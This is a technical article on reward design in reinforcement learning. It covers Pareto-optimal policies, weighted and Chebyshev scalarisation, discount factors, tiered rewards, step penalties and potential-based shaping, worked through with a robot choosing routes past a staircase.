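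The set of Pareto-optimal policies can be much larger than a convex coverage set. For example, suppose an agent passes ten junctions, numbered 0 to 9, and at junction k chooses either 2ᵏ points for speed or 2ᵏ points for safety, scaled to cancel the discounting. Each of the 1,024 deterministic policies splits the same 1,023 points differently, so all of them are Pareto-optimal. A convex coverage set can consist of just two of these policies, the one that always chooses speed and the one that always chooses safety.

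### Why the weights must be positive

The argument behind the three-tier rule works for any number of objectives. If one policy dominates another, it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one, so its weighted sum is higher when all the weights are positive. A policy that maximises this sum therefore cannot be dominated, which means it is Pareto-optimal.

The argument fails when a weight is zero, because the only improvement may be on the objective with that weight. If a is 0, for example, Wait ties with Long. With a zero weight, an optimal policy is guaranteed only to be weakly Pareto-optimal, meaning that no policy is strictly better on every objective.

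Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, make a small mistake in a lemma about an agent that serves two people. The lemma states that a policy is Pareto-optimal if and only if it maximises a weighted sum, but allows one weight to be zero. An agent that gives one person no weight might waste something that person wants, even if saving it would leave the other no worse off.

### When every Pareto-optimal policy has weights

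Conversely, in a finite MDP where the agent may randomise, each Pareto-optimal policy is optimal for some positive weights.

The reason is that the achievable value vectors form a polytope, a region with flat faces and a finite number of corners. Let ρ(s, a) again be the expected discounted number of times that the agent takes action a in state s. Non-negative numbers ρ(s, a) come from some policy exactly when, in every state s′, their total over actions equals the probability of starting in s′ plus γ times the expected discounted flow into s′ from all states. These conditions are linear, so the possible ρ form a polytope. Each objective's value is a weighted total of the ρ(s, a), so the achievable value vectors form one too. *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* (2024) proves that deterministic policies achieve all corners of this value polytope and that the Pareto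 front lies on its boundary.

Now take a Pareto-optimal value vector v. Among the achievable vectors v′ that are at least as good as v on every objective, look for the one with the largest total gain, (v′₁ − v₁) + … + (v′_d − v_d). The largest gain is zero, because nothing dominates v. This search is a linear program, and the duality theorem for linear programs supplies a number λᵢ ≥ 0 for each constraint v′ᵢ ≥ vᵢ, such that v also maximises

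(1 + λ₁)v′₁ + … + (1 + λ_d)v′_d

over all achievable vectors, with the constraints removed. Every weight is at least 1, so all of them are positive.

The flat faces matter because a curved edge can contain Pareto-optimal points that no strictly positive weights select. If the achievable vectors filled a quarter of a disc, with both values non-negative and v₁² + v₂² ≤ 1, then (1, 0) would be Pareto-optimal, but any positive weight on the second objective, however small, would favour another point on the curved edge. Problems with infinitely many states or actions can have such edges.

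A policy can also be optimal for some weights without being the only optimal policy. At b/a = 1.71, Short and Long tie, and so does every policy that chooses randomly between them. A designer who wants the robot to take Short exactly 40% of the time therefore has to program that probability directly.

### A Pareto-optimal behaviour that no weights select

If the robot must pick one of its five behaviours without randomising, the converse fails. Middle is Pareto-optimal, both step by step and on the totals. At γ = 0.9, it beats Long only if b/a is below 1 and Short only if b/a is above 2.19. No ratio meets both conditions, so no three-tier reward makes Middle optimal.

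*Distributional Multi-Objective Decision Making* (2023) defines the convex hull as the set of policies that no mixture of other policies dominates, and Middle is not in it. A robot that takes Short 40% of the time and Long 60% has an X_g of 0.581 and an X_o of 0.029, both better than Middle's totals of 0.561 and 0.030.

The mixture doesn't dominate Middle when the two are compared step by step, though. Middle has a 95% chance of having arrived by step 5, whereas the mixture has a 36% chance, because Long arrives at step 6. No other mixture of the five behaviours dominates Middle either. To match Middle's record of no falls before step 5, a mixture has to exclude Short and Quit, and of the remaining behaviours only Middle arrives by step 5. A designer with a deadline at step 5 would have good reason to choose Middle. An undiscounted reward of 1 for arriving by step 5, 0 for arriving later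 and −1 for a fall gives Middle an expected return of 0.9, Short 0.8 and Long 0. But this reward depends on the time, so the state has to include a clock.

Whether a coin toss is an acceptable substitute depends on the task. Hayes and colleagues point out that patients would probably object to a random choice of medicine, and that nobody should consider a dam controller that might flood the town below, however good its average performance. But if the same robot makes the trip a thousand times, the mixture produces about 40 falls and Middle about 50, and few owners would care which trips were risky.

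If policies cannot be random, they may need memory. Suppose an agent in a single state can choose rewards of (1, 0), (0, 1) or (0.4, 0.4) at every step, with γ = 0.9. Always repeating one action gives (10, 0), (0, 10) or (4, 4), and none of these dominates another. Alternating between the first two actions gives (5.26, 4.74), which dominates (4, 4). An ordinary MDP with one reward always has an optimal policy without memory, so designers used to one reward can easily overlook policies with memory.

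### The discount factor is part of the preference

At γ = 0.5, Middle is optimal when b/a is between 7.57 and 9. The behaviours and their risks are the same as before, and only the value of time has changed. The table shows which ratios make each behaviour optimal.

| γ | Short | Middle | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | below 7.57 | 7.57 to 9 | above 9 |
| 0.9 | below 1.71 | never | above 1.71 |
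| 0.99 | never | never | always |

Middle reaches the bay one step before Long. At γ = 0.5, saving that step doubles the value of arriving, which can make up for a 5% risk of a fall. At γ = 0.9, it adds only 11%. In general, Middle beats Long if b/a is below 19 − 20γ, and it beats Short if b/a is above (18 − 19γ²)/(2 − γ²). A single ratio can meet both conditions only when γ is below about 0.618.

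The designer has to choose γ and b/a together, because both affect which behaviour is optimal. For the robot, raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 while keeping b/a at 1 switches the optimal behaviour from Short to Long, as a large change in the staircase's penalty would. Many engineers instead treat γ as a technical setting and adjust it until training goes well.

Two questions about risk are enough to determine both. The designer first decides how high the risk of a fall must be before the robot should stay where it is rather than set out for the bay. Call this risk p. At p, going and staying are equally good, so a(1 − p) = bp and b/a = (1 − p)/p. The designer then decides what risk q is worth taking to arrive at step 3 instead of arriving at step 6 with certainty. At q, the two routes tie, so

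1 − q − (b/a)q = γ³, which gives γ³ = 1 − q/p.

If the designer answers 10% and 1%, then b/a = 9 and γ ≈ 0.965. With a background reward of zero, the designer can set the reward to +1 at the bay and −9 at the staircase. If the designer keeps γ at 0.9 with the same two rewards, the robot will accept a risk of up to 2.7% to save three steps, almost three times the 1% the designer wanted.

Asking how much risk the designer would accept to save ten steps tests whether the model fits at all. The earlier answers imply a risk of about 3%. If the designer would accept 8%, no combination of γ and b/a describes their preferences, and they need a different kind of utility function.

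### Utility of the average or average utility

Hayes and colleagues recommend a "utility-based approach", in which the designer first collects what is known about the user's utility function and decides whether the policy may randomise, then chooses which set of policies to compute and which algorithm to use. For example, if the objectives are quantities of goods that the user will sell at market prices, the utility is a weighted sum, so a convex coverage set is enough even before anyone knows the prices.

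If the utility function isn't a weighted sum, it matters whether the designer applies it before or after averaging over runs. Suppose a robot delivers boxes to two hospital wards, and the utility is the number of boxes that the worse-off ward receives. Under one policy, in each run, one ward chosen by a fair coin flip gets ten boxes and the other gets none. Under another policy, each ward gets four boxes in every run.

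- Utility of the expected return: the coin-toss policy delivers an average of five boxes to each ward, so its utility is 5, and the steady policy's is 4.
- Expected utility of each run's return: one ward gets nothing in every run of the coin-toss policy, so its utility is 0, and the steady policy's is still 4.

The literature calls these criteria scalarised expected returns (SER) and expected scalarised returns (ESR). SER suits a hospital that stores boxes and cares about the monthly total, while ESR suits one that needs supplies every day. Hayes and colleagues make the same distinction with a commuter, who can be late on some days if the employer is flexible but has to consider every trip if lateness brings a fine. With a weighted sum, the criteria agree, because the average of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the averages.

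The choice of criterion can also change the robot's route. Suppose the designer gives 1 point if the discounted goal reward is at least 0.59, which a single run achieves by arriving at step 5 or earlier, and subtracts the discounted penalty for a fall. If the designer applies this formula to each run, Short scores 0.827, Middle 0.920 and Long 0, so Middle is best. If the designer applies it to the averages, Short scores 0.927 and Middle scores below zero, because Middle's average goal reward of 0.561 is under the threshold. A designer who wanted a deadline but optimised the averages would therefore get Short, the riskiest of the three routes.

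ESR is also harder to optimise. Standard algorithms rely on the Bellman equation, which lets an agent plan for future rewards without tracking past ones. Under a non-linear utility, the value of one more box depends on how many boxes each ward already has, so the state has to include the rewards collected so far.

### Non-linear scalarisation

Non-linear functions of the average can select policies that weighted sums miss. A common one, named after Chebyshev, compares each policy with an ideal point that has the best achievable value on every objective. It picks the policy whose largest weighted shortfall from that point is smallest.

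For the robot at γ = 0.9, the ideal point combines Short's X_g of 0.656 with Long's X_o of 0. With a weight of 1 on the goal and 3 on the obstacle, the largest weighted shortfalls are 0.219 for Short, 0.095 for Middle and 0.125 for Long, so the method chooses Middle. If the robot may choose at random, taking Short about 36% of the time and Long otherwise lowers the largest weighted shortfall to 0.079, so Middle is again not chosen.

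The Chebyshev method is flexible, but it guarantees only weak Pareto-optimality unless the designer adds a small weighted sum to break ties. It also can't be turned into an ordinary reward, because Skalse and Abate proved that a Markov reward can reproduce a ranking based on several returns only if a weighted sum of those returns does. The designer therefore needs a specialised algorithm and can no longer rely on three numbers that work in every environment.

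### Objectives with different discount factors

A designer may feel that reaching the goal is worth less the later it happens, but that a fall is equally bad whenever it happens. The goal then has a discount factor of, say, 0.9, and the obstacle has a discount factor of 1. Pitis (2023) proves in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* that, in general, no Markov reward can combine such objectives without giving up a basic requirement of consistent choice.

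His example is a person who enjoys both work and play. Playing gives 0.5 a day with a discount factor of 0.5, and working gives 0.3 a day with a discount factor of 0.9. Adding up the two values gives these totals:

| Plan | Value today |
|---|---|
| Play for ever | 1.00 |
| Work for ever | 3.00 |
| Play today, then work for ever | 3.20 |
| Play for two days, then work for ever | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow. But tomorrow the person faces the same choice with the same numbers, and again prefers to play for one day first. Someone who recalculates every morning plays forever, which is the worst of the four plans.

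Pitis requires each objective and the combined preference to satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. Today's ranking of tomorrow's options must match tomorrow's ranking, and the combined preference must be indifferent between two options whenever every objective is. The method must also work for any set of objectives and take all of them into account. Under these axioms, the combined value must be a weighted sum with fixed weights. Consistency over time then requires the combined discount factor to equal that of each objective, which is impossible if the objectives have different ones. If all the discount factors are equal, the requirements no longer conflict and the result supports ordinary weighted sums.

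The remedy is for the agent to multiply each objective's weight by that objective's discount factor after each step. On day two, playing is worth 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and working is worth 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27, so the person works, and the ratio of working's value to playing's grows every day after that. The agent has to remember only one extra number per objective, and including those numbers in the state makes the reward Markov again.

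The robot has the same problem if falls are not discounted. With a = b = 1, Short is worth 0.656 − 0.1 = 0.556 at the start and Long is worth 0.531, so the robot should take Short. If it reaches the same junction ten steps later, arrival has lost about 65% of its value but a fall is just as bad. Measured from the start, Short is then worth 0.129 and Long 0.185, so the robot should take Long. A reward that depends only on the robot's position can't make it choose differently the two times.

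Pitis doesn't claim that consistency is always desirable. Under his remedy, the preferences held at the first step govern every later one, which is questionable for a system that will serve people for decades. He suggests gradually forgetting the old weights. In a version of the example where the person's taste in play changes over the first ten days, judged by the first day's standards, keeping the original plan forever is worth 3.200 and following each day's own preferences is worth 2.635. Retaining 90% of the old weights at each step is worth 3.105, and the person still ends up following the new taste.

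### People with different beliefs

Fixed weights can also fail when the objectives belong to different people who disagree about the facts. In Critch and Russell's example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake after seeing its colour. Neither cares about the colour, but Alice is 90% sure the cake is red and Bob is 90% sure it is green. Each values half the cake at 20 and the whole cake at 30.

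A robot that weights Alice's and Bob's utilities equally splits the cake, and each of them gets a utility of 20. Suppose it instead gives the whole cake, worth 30 to whoever gets it, to Alice if it is red and to Bob if it is green. Alice is 90% sure the cake is red and Bob is 90% sure it is green, so each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27 and prefers this policy. No fixed weights on their utilities produce it, since the robot gives everything to Alice if her weight is above 2/3, everything to Bob if her weight is below 1/3, and splits the cake in between.

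Critch and Russell prove that a Pareto-optimal agent must multiply each person's weight by the probability that person assigned to what the agent has observed. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake is red, the weights become 0.9 and 0.1, and Alice gets all of it, as if she had won a bet with Bob. If they share the same beliefs, the weights never change, and the result reduces to John Harsanyi's theorem that a Pareto-optimal policy maximises a fixed weighted sum.

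One can reasonably object to calling this an improvement, because the bet gives Alice and Bob an expected total of 30, whatever the true chance that the cake is red, while splitting the cake gives them 40. Both prefer the bet only because at least one of them is wrong about the colour. Critch and Russell assume that Alice and Bob know each other's beliefs and still don't want to change their own, and concede that the loser has to stay willing to honour the agreement. If a robot's owners disagree about how slippery the stairs are, testing the stairs may serve them better than building their disagreement into the reward.

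### Weights in advance or a choice from the front

A designer can compute the Pareto front and let a person choose from it instead of fixing the weights. *On Generalization Across Environments In Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls this the axiomatic approach and argues that the utility-based approach needs a utility function that someone can write down in advance. This does not always hold, because a designer can compute a convex coverage set knowing only that the utility is some weighted sum. Hayes and colleagues object to the axiomatic approach, arguing that the full front is often too large to compute and contains many policies that no actual user would want.

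Seeing the options helps people who can't state their preferences. Hayes and colleagues describe planners who treat a city's pollution as one objective. When the planners look at maps of each traffic policy's effects, they notice that pollution is high around a school, which they would not have learned from choosing a weight. They can then make pollution near schools a separate objective.

For two objectives, a simple version of Optimistic Linear Support finds a convex coverage set. Hayes and colleagues trace the method to planning under partial observation. The search finds the best policy at each extreme of the weights, calculates the weight ratio at which the two policies tie, and solves the problem again at that ratio. If a new policy does better there, the search repeats the process between the new policy and each of the previous two. For the robot at γ = 0.5, Short and Long tie at b/a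 = 7.75, where Middle beats both. The search then checks the ties at 7.57 and 9, finds nothing better and stops. At γ = 0.9, it stops after checking 1.71 and never finds Middle. A front with N corners takes 2N − 1 runs of an ordinary planning algorithm.

*Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) shows that, for long-run average costs, the front is a continuous surface made of flat pieces, and that neighbouring corners correspond to deterministic policies that differ in a single state. A program can therefore search locally, checking only policies that change one action from the current corner, though the number of corners can still be large. Average cost suits machines that run indefinitely, but like average reward, it ignores any finite delay.

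If randomising is unacceptable, the corners aren't enough. Watanabe, Renninger and colleagues (2025), in *Learning specifications for reactive synthesis with safety constraints*, compute the entire front for deterministic strategies, including points like Middle that weighted sums miss. They exclude random strategies because they care about what the robot does in one deployment, not its average over many. In one example, an underwater robot must visit a shipwreck and a school of fish while avoiding coral, and it trades running costs against its operators' preferences for how to do the task. They treat the surroundings as an opponent, so each point on the front is a bound that holds however the surroundings behave. They prove that the algorithm finds the whole front, and in their experiments costs and preferences stayed within the predicted bounds. The method requires a finite model of the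 robot and its surroundings, and planning against an opponent can be too cautious when the main danger is chance.

When the objectives are learned from people's comparisons, the front may have gaps, because Drago and colleagues don't guarantee that their method recovers every Pareto-optimal policy, even for two objectives. The gaps depend on κ, the setting for how strongly conflict leads people to answer "incomparable". If the designer sets κ five times too high, positive weights on the learned objectives correspond to true weights between 0.4 and 0.6, so the true ratio never exceeds 1.5. For the robot at γ = 0.9, Long would then never be an option, although it is the only one of the three candidates that never falls. With three objectives, the guarantee of Pareto optimality is only approximate for some weights. For those weights, no other policy is better than the resulting one on every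 objective by more than a quarter of the largest range of any objective.

Exact methods for computing a front need the transition probabilities, and the front changes whenever those probabilities do. A fixed ratio, by contrast, works in buildings the designer has never seen, but nobody knows in advance what it will lead to there.

The two approaches can be combined, because each choice from a front limits the ratio b/a. At γ = 0.9, a person who prefers Long to Short when Short's risk of a fall is p must have a ratio above 0.271/p − 1. Choosing Long at a risk of 5% puts the ratio above 4.42, and choosing Short at a risk of 1% puts it below 26.1. A few such choices narrow the range enough to set a reward for other buildings. But if the person picks Middle from the front for deterministic policies, no ratio makes that route optimal at γ = 0.9. The designer then has to change γ, add a clock to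 the state, or program the route directly.

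## Adding levels for subgoals and speeding up learning

A three-tier reward gives the robot no information about its progress until it reaches the bay or the staircase. In a large building, a robot that explores at random may take a very long time to find the bay. The designer often knows of subgoals, such as a door the robot has to pass through first, and can reward the robot for reaching them. But the three-tier guarantee requires all states between the start and the goal to have the same reward, and rewarding subgoals breaks this condition.

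### The k-tier rule

Zhou and colleagues allow any number k of tiers, numbered from the worst, tier 1, to the goal tier, k. Only the goal tier has to be absorbing. Every state in tier i gives the reward r_i, and the rewards must satisfy

r_i < r_{i+1}/(1 − γ) for every i below k, and r_k ≤ 0.

The right-hand side is the return from staying in the next tier up for ever. A single step in one tier therefore has to be worse than an eternity in the tier above it. In their experiments, Zhou and colleagues set r_k = 0 and work downwards with r_i = r_{i+1}/(1 − γ) − δ, where δ is a small positive number. With four tiers, γ = 0.9 and δ = 0.1, this gives:

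| Tier | Example | Reward per step | Return from staying for ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | loading bay | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | space near the bay | −0.1 | −1 |
| 2 | open floor | −1.1 | −11 |
| 1 | staircase | −11.1 | −111 |

The rewards grow quickly in magnitude. In a six-tier example on a nine-by-nine grid, the reward is −0.1 beside the goal and about −17,000 in the starting corner. Pareto-optimality doesn't require all rewards to be at or below zero, but Zhou and colleagues keep them there because step penalties speed up exploration.

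The formula also sets the trade-off between speed and safety, perhaps without the designer noticing. With three tiers, it gives 0 for the bay, −0.1 for the floor and −1.1 for the staircase. If a fall ends the run after a single staircase reward, a is 1 and b is 0.1, so b/a is 0.1 and the robot takes Short. If the robot instead receives the staircase reward at every step, b/a is 10 and it takes Long. Changing δ makes no difference, because every reward is proportional to it. The rule also permits a staircase reward below −2.71, where the robot switches to Long even if a fall ends the run.

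### Whether the agent climbs as fast as possible

Zhou and colleagues argue that a k-tier reward produces a "ratchet-like policy", under which the agent moves to higher tiers as fast as possible and does not fall back. For an agent in tier i, they treat the lower tiers as obstacles and the higher tiers as goals, and apply the three-tier theorem. But that theorem assumes that all goals have the same value and that nothing happens after the agent reaches one. With more tiers, the agent's return also depends on where it can go next.

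Suppose an agent in tier 2 can move to a tier-3 state that leads only to tier 1, where it would stay forever. Moving up returns −1.1 − 0.09 − 89.91 = −91.1, while staying in tier 2 returns −11. The agent therefore correctly stays in tier 2, even though it could reach tier 3 in one step.

Even without traps, the claim can fail because of chance. Suppose one action takes the agent from tier 2 to a permanent tier-3 state with certainty. Another takes it straight to the goal with probability 0.9, and otherwise leaves it in tier 2 for one more step, after which it reaches the goal. The certain move returns −1.1 − 0.9 = −2.0. The gamble has an expected return of −1.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 × 1.1 = −1.199, so the agent gambles. It does so even though the certain move is more likely to reach a higher tier at step 1 (100% against 90%), though most designers would be happy with the gamble here.

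They might be less happy if the unlucky outcome were a step in tier 1 instead of tier 2. If that outcome has probability p, the gamble's expected return is −1.1 − 9.99p, which is better than −2.0 whenever p is below about 9%. The agent then risks falling back even though it had a guaranteed way to move up and stay there.

The claim does hold in deterministic environments where every state has an action that leads to the same tier or a higher one. If an agent in tier j drops to a lower tier, its first step there gives at most r_{j−1}. No later reward is positive, so the return from that step on is also at most r_{j−1}. If the agent instead stays in tier j or higher, its return is at least r_j/(1 − γ), which is greater than r_{j−1} under the rule. An optimal policy therefore never drops to a lower tier.

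If two routes from tier i never drop, and one reaches a higher tier at step m while the other does so later, they earn the same up to step m − 1. From step m on, the first can earn at least r_{i+1}/(1 − γ), while the second earns at most r_i. The rule again makes the first amount larger, so the agent reaches a higher tier as early as it can without dropping.

The same property can keep the robot from ever reaching the bay. Suppose the robot starts on open floor and the only way to the bay leads through an alcove, which the designer has put in tier 3 because it is close to the bay. The robot enters the alcove at step 1. To go on, it has to cross open floor again at step 2 before it reaches the bay at step 3. Staying in the alcove for ever returns −2.0, and going on returns

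−1.1 − 0.09 − 0.891 = −2.081.

The robot stays in the alcove, although going on dominates staying in the step-by-step order on goals and obstacles. So the three-tier guarantee does not carry over to the k-tier rule. The robot leaves only if r₂ > r₃/(1 − γ), which is exactly what the rule forbids. With −2 for the floor, −1 for the alcove and 0 for the bay, it would leave, because going on returns −4.52 and staying returns −11. (The staircase would then have to give less than −20 if a fall ends the run.)

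A designer who uses the k-tier rule therefore has to check that the agent can get from each subgoal to the next without stepping down a tier. This is easy when the subgoal is something the agent cannot lose, such as an open door or a collected key. It is harder when the tiers depend on distance, because walls can force the agent to move away from the goal before reaching it.

### Time spent in each tier

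In a theorem about all k tiers, Zhou and colleagues also state that no policy has, by every step, visited tier 1 at most as often as the optimal policy and every other tier at least as often. (At least one comparison has to be strict, since otherwise the optimal policy would itself be a counterexample.) The theorem is false under their definition of a visit, which is being in the tier for the first time. In the alcove example, the policy that stays and the policy that goes on both first visit tier 2 at step 0 and tier 3 at step 1, and neither visits tier 1. The policy that goes on also visits the goal, yet staying is optimal.

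The proof works if "visit" means any step spent in a tier. It adds up a reward for every such step, and it relies on the probabilities of being in the various tiers adding up to 1 at each step. Neither is right for first visits. Let D_m(t) be the extra expected time that a rival policy has spent in tier m by step t, compared with the optimal one. If D_m(t) is never negative for tiers 2 to k, the rival's return is higher by

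(1 − γ) × sum over t of γ^t [(r₂ − r₁)D₂(t) + … + (r_k − r₁)D_k(t)].

This is positive whenever r₁ is the lowest reward and any of the extra times is positive. The order of the other rewards does not matter, so rewards of −1, 0, −0.5 and −0.9 for tiers 1 to 4 also satisfy the theorem, even though they make the agent prefer tier 2 to the goal.

Using the whole order of the rewards gives a stronger result. By Weng's formula for ordinal rewards, the return depends on the discounted time spent at or above each tier, weighted by the gap between that tier's reward and the next one down. If rewards strictly increase from tier to tier, no policy can spend at least as much discounted time as the optimal one at or above every tier, and more at or above some tier. Rewards of −4, −3, −2 and −1 give this guarantee, as do the exponential ones above, but they make different trade-offs between tiers. In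 the alcove example, staying gives 9 discounted steps at tier 3 or above and none at the goal, while going on gives 8.19 and 7.29. The k-tier rewards give time at tier 3 or above a weight of 1 and time at the goal a weight of 0.1, so staying has the higher return.

As with Weng's order, absorbing states have to keep giving their reward at every step. A goal with reward 0 does this automatically. But if a staircase ends the run after giving its reward once, the robot receives 0 per step from then on, just as it would at the bay, so the designer still needs r₁ < r₂/(1 − γ).

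### Step penalties and exploration

Most of the evidence on learning speed concerns Q-learning. For each state s and action a, the algorithm keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the return from taking a in s and acting as well as possible afterwards. After each step, it moves Q(s, a) part of the way towards the reward plus γ times the highest Q-value in the next state. A greedy agent takes the action with the highest Q-value.

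If all Q-values start at zero and only the goal gives a reward, every update leaves them at zero until the agent finds the goal by chance. Suppose 20 states lie in a line, and in each state one action moves the agent forward and the other sends it back to the start. An agent that chooses at random has to pick the forward action 20 times in a row, which takes about 2.1 million steps on average.

With a penalty for each step, the Q-value of an action falls below zero once the agent has tried it, so the agent prefers actions it has not tried yet. *Complexity Analysis of Real-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Koenig and Simmons, 1993) proves that this makes reaching the goal tractable in deterministic environments. According to the summary of this result in *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning* (Sowerby, Zhou and Littman, 2022), the time to learn can grow exponentially with the number of states when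 only the goal gives a reward, but with a step penalty it grows at most in proportion to |A||S|², where |A| is the number of actions and |S| the number of states. For the 20 states in a row, |A||S|² is 800.

The designer can get the same benefit by raising the initial Q-values instead of changing the reward. In *The Effect of Representation and Knowledge on Goal-Directed Exploration with Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms*, Koenig and Simmons prove tight bounds for both methods and show that prior knowledge of how the states connect speeds up learning further.

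### Action gaps

Rewards with the same optimal policy can differ widely in learning speed. Sowerby and colleagues drew about 10 million random rewards for Russell and Norvig's lava grid, with a separate value for each state. Only about 5,000 of them made a chosen target policy optimal. When they ran Q-learning for 10,000 steps with each of these, the agent's preferred action matched the target far more often with some rewards than with others.

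A large action gap, the difference in value between the best and second-best actions in a state, helps speed up learning. If the gap is small, small errors in the value estimates can make the agent choose wrongly. A low subjective discount also helps. Sowerby and colleagues use this term for the lowest discount factor at which the target policy remains optimal. When it is low, the agent can find the right action without looking far ahead.

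Their test case is a chain of 60 states with γ = 0.95, where the agent starts at one end and the goal is at the other. Three rewards have these smallest action gaps:

| Reward at the goal | Reward elsewhere | Action gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.0024 |
| 0 | −1 | 0.0485 |
| 1 | −1 | 0.0509 |

At the start, 59 steps from the goal, the wrong action leaves the agent where it is and wastes one step. By the definitions of the rewards, this lowers the discounted return by 0.95⁵⁹ = 0.0485 with the step penalty, but by only 5% of that with the goal reward. In the experiment, agents trained with the two rewards that include penalties performed similarly, and both learned faster than agents trained with the goal reward.

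But the gap cannot be the whole explanation. A goal reward of 20 has the same gap as the step penalty, but if all Q-values start at zero, multiplying every reward by 20 does not change what a greedy agent does, and it still moves at random until it finds the goal. The gap is a useful measure only if the rewards have fixed limits, and Sowerby and colleagues restrict them to between −1 and 1.

Subgoals can also slow learning. Sowerby and colleagues put 19 subgoals on the chain, one every three states. When each subgoal gave −0.7 instead of the usual −1, the agent learned more slowly than with no subgoals at all. When the subgoal rewards rose gradually towards the goal, it learned much faster. Giving every state its own reward worked well if a linear program chose the values, but badly if the action gap was close to zero.

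Like the one in Abel and colleagues' test, this linear program sets rewards to maximize a margin, in this case between the target action and any other. On the lava grid, it changed the step reward from −0.04 to −0.0223 and the goal reward from +1 to +0.6119, and left the lava reward at −1. The number of correct actions in 100,000 steps rose modestly, from 83,666 to 88,364. The method needs the transition probabilities and the target policy, so the designer must already have solved the problem. Zhou and colleagues call it impractical for this reason, and offer tiers as a way to get rising rewards without that knowledge.

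### Potential-based shaping

A designer who wants to reward subgoals without changing the optimal policy can use potential-based shaping. A simple bonus can change that policy. If the robot gets +1 each time it enters the space near the bay, it can step in and out forever, and with γ = 0.9 those bonuses have a discounted total of 4.74, which is more than it would get from a bay that gives +1.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, trace several well-known failures of this kind to bonuses of the wrong form. They assign each state a number Φ(s), called its potential, and add

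F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from s to s′. If the space near the bay has potential 1 and the rest of the floor has 0, stepping in adds 0.9 and stepping out subtracts 1. The second amount comes one step later and so counts for 0.9, and the two cancel.

The same cancellation happens over a whole run. After N steps, the discounted bonuses add up to γ^N Φ(s_N) − Φ(s₀), because every potential in between is added once and subtracted once. If the run never ends, the first term shrinks to zero. If it ends, the designer has to set the potential of the final state to zero. Every policy's return then changes by the same amount, −Φ(s₀), so the ranking of policies stays the same. Ng and colleagues also prove that any other addition can make a worse policy optimal unless the designer knows more about the environment. *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (2025) emphasises that the designer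 may choose any potential.

This solves the alcove problem. If the three-tier reward is +1 for the bay, 0 for the floor and −1 for the staircase, we can add potentials of 0.2 for open floor and 0.5 for the alcove. Going on to the bay then has a return of 0.729 − 0.2 = 0.529, and staying in the alcove has a return of −0.2, so the robot goes on. The step back onto open floor still has a reward of −0.32, which may slow learning but does not change the optimal policy. The three-tier guarantee therefore holds for any choice of potentials.

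The guarantee can fail if the potential is not zero when a run ends. Suppose the program gives the staircase a potential of 2 because it is near the bay, and never resets it. Quit then gains 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. Before subtracting the common Φ(s₀), this raises Quit's return to 0.9, while the next best, Short, has a return of 0.729. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the potential must also be zero when the software cuts off a run after a fixed number of steps.

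Shaping preserves the optimal policy but can make learning faster or slower. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proves that a Q-learner with shaping makes the same updates as one without shaping whose Q-values start higher by Φ(s). The proof is by induction. If the two learners have changed their Q-values by the same amounts so far, the next step also changes them by the same amount. Since Φ(s) is the same for every action in a state, it does not affect which action has the highest Q-value, and the two learners behave identically.

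The step penalty is a special case. Suppose γ is 0.95, the goal gives a reward of 20, and every other state has a potential of 20. Each step that doesn't reach the goal gets a reward of 19 − 20 = −1, and the move into the goal gets 20 − 20 = 0. So an agent with a penalty of 1 per step and initial Q-values of zero behaves like an agent that is rewarded only with the 20 at the goal and starts with every Q-value at 20. It explores well because it starts by overestimating every action. Wiewiora warns that potentials that are too low have the opposite effect and can make learning time exponential.

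Müller and Kudenko turn this into a test for potentials. If all Q-values start at Q₀, the first update raises an action's Q-value when the shaped reward is above (1 − γ)Q₀ and lowers it when the reward is below. Moves to a higher potential should therefore give a shaped reward above (1 − γ)Q₀, and all other moves should give one below it. If Q₀ is zero, the goal gives +1, and every other step gives 0, then the potentials of non-final states must lie between 0 and 1.

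Even then, small improvements can be penalised. At γ = 0.9, moving from a potential of 0.5 to 0.55 adds 0.495 − 0.5 = −0.005 to the reward. Müller and Kudenko reduce this problem with potentials that grow exponentially. They also add a constant to all potentials except those of final states, to cancel the effect of the step reward and of Q₀.

Their experiments show how sensitive learning is to the starting Q-values. On a 25-by-25 grid, they used the true value of each state as its potential, which is the best guidance a potential can give. With Q-values starting at −1 or +1, the agent had not learned the task after 100,000 steps. Starting at 0, it learned quickly but took long to become stable, and starting at 0.01 removed that problem. In Mountain Car, where a weak car must rock back and forth to climb a hill and receives −1 per step, a neural network learned best with the constant that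 cancels the −1. In a grid with the same step penalty, though, the correct constant made some runs learn very quickly and others not at all, because the large negative potentials rewarded the agent for being in whatever state it had reached when the run was cut off.

### Experiments with Tiered Reward

Zhou and colleagues compare Tiered Reward with two alternatives. "Action penalty" gives −1 per step and +1 at the goal. "Tier-based shaping" adds shaping to the action penalty, using each state's tier reward as its potential. Only Tiered Reward and tier-based shaping use the designer's knowledge of the subgoals, so part of any advantage they have over the action penalty comes from that extra information.

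The first test is the Flag Grid, which Ng and colleagues introduced. The agent must collect four flags in order and then reach the goal, and 20% of its moves are random. The number of flags collected defines five tiers, and the goal is the sixth. The agent cannot lose a flag, so this task suits the k-tier rule. Across 30 runs with Q-learning, the agent learned fastest with Tiered Reward. With tier-based shaping, it learned orders of magnitude more slowly than even with the action penalty.

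The reason is the size and sign of the potentials. At γ = 0.9 and δ = 0.1, the lowest of the six tiers has a reward of −1,111.1. Used as a potential, that reward adds (1 − 0.9) × 1,111.1 = 111.1 to every step that stays in the tier, so the agent earns about 110 per step for wandering without a flag. By Wiewiora's result, this is the same as starting the Q-values in that tier at −1,111.1, although no policy can return less than −10 under the action penalty. Whichever action the agent tries first then looks far better than the untried ones, so the agent keeps repeating it. Müller and Kudenko's conditions would have kept the potentials between −1 and 1.

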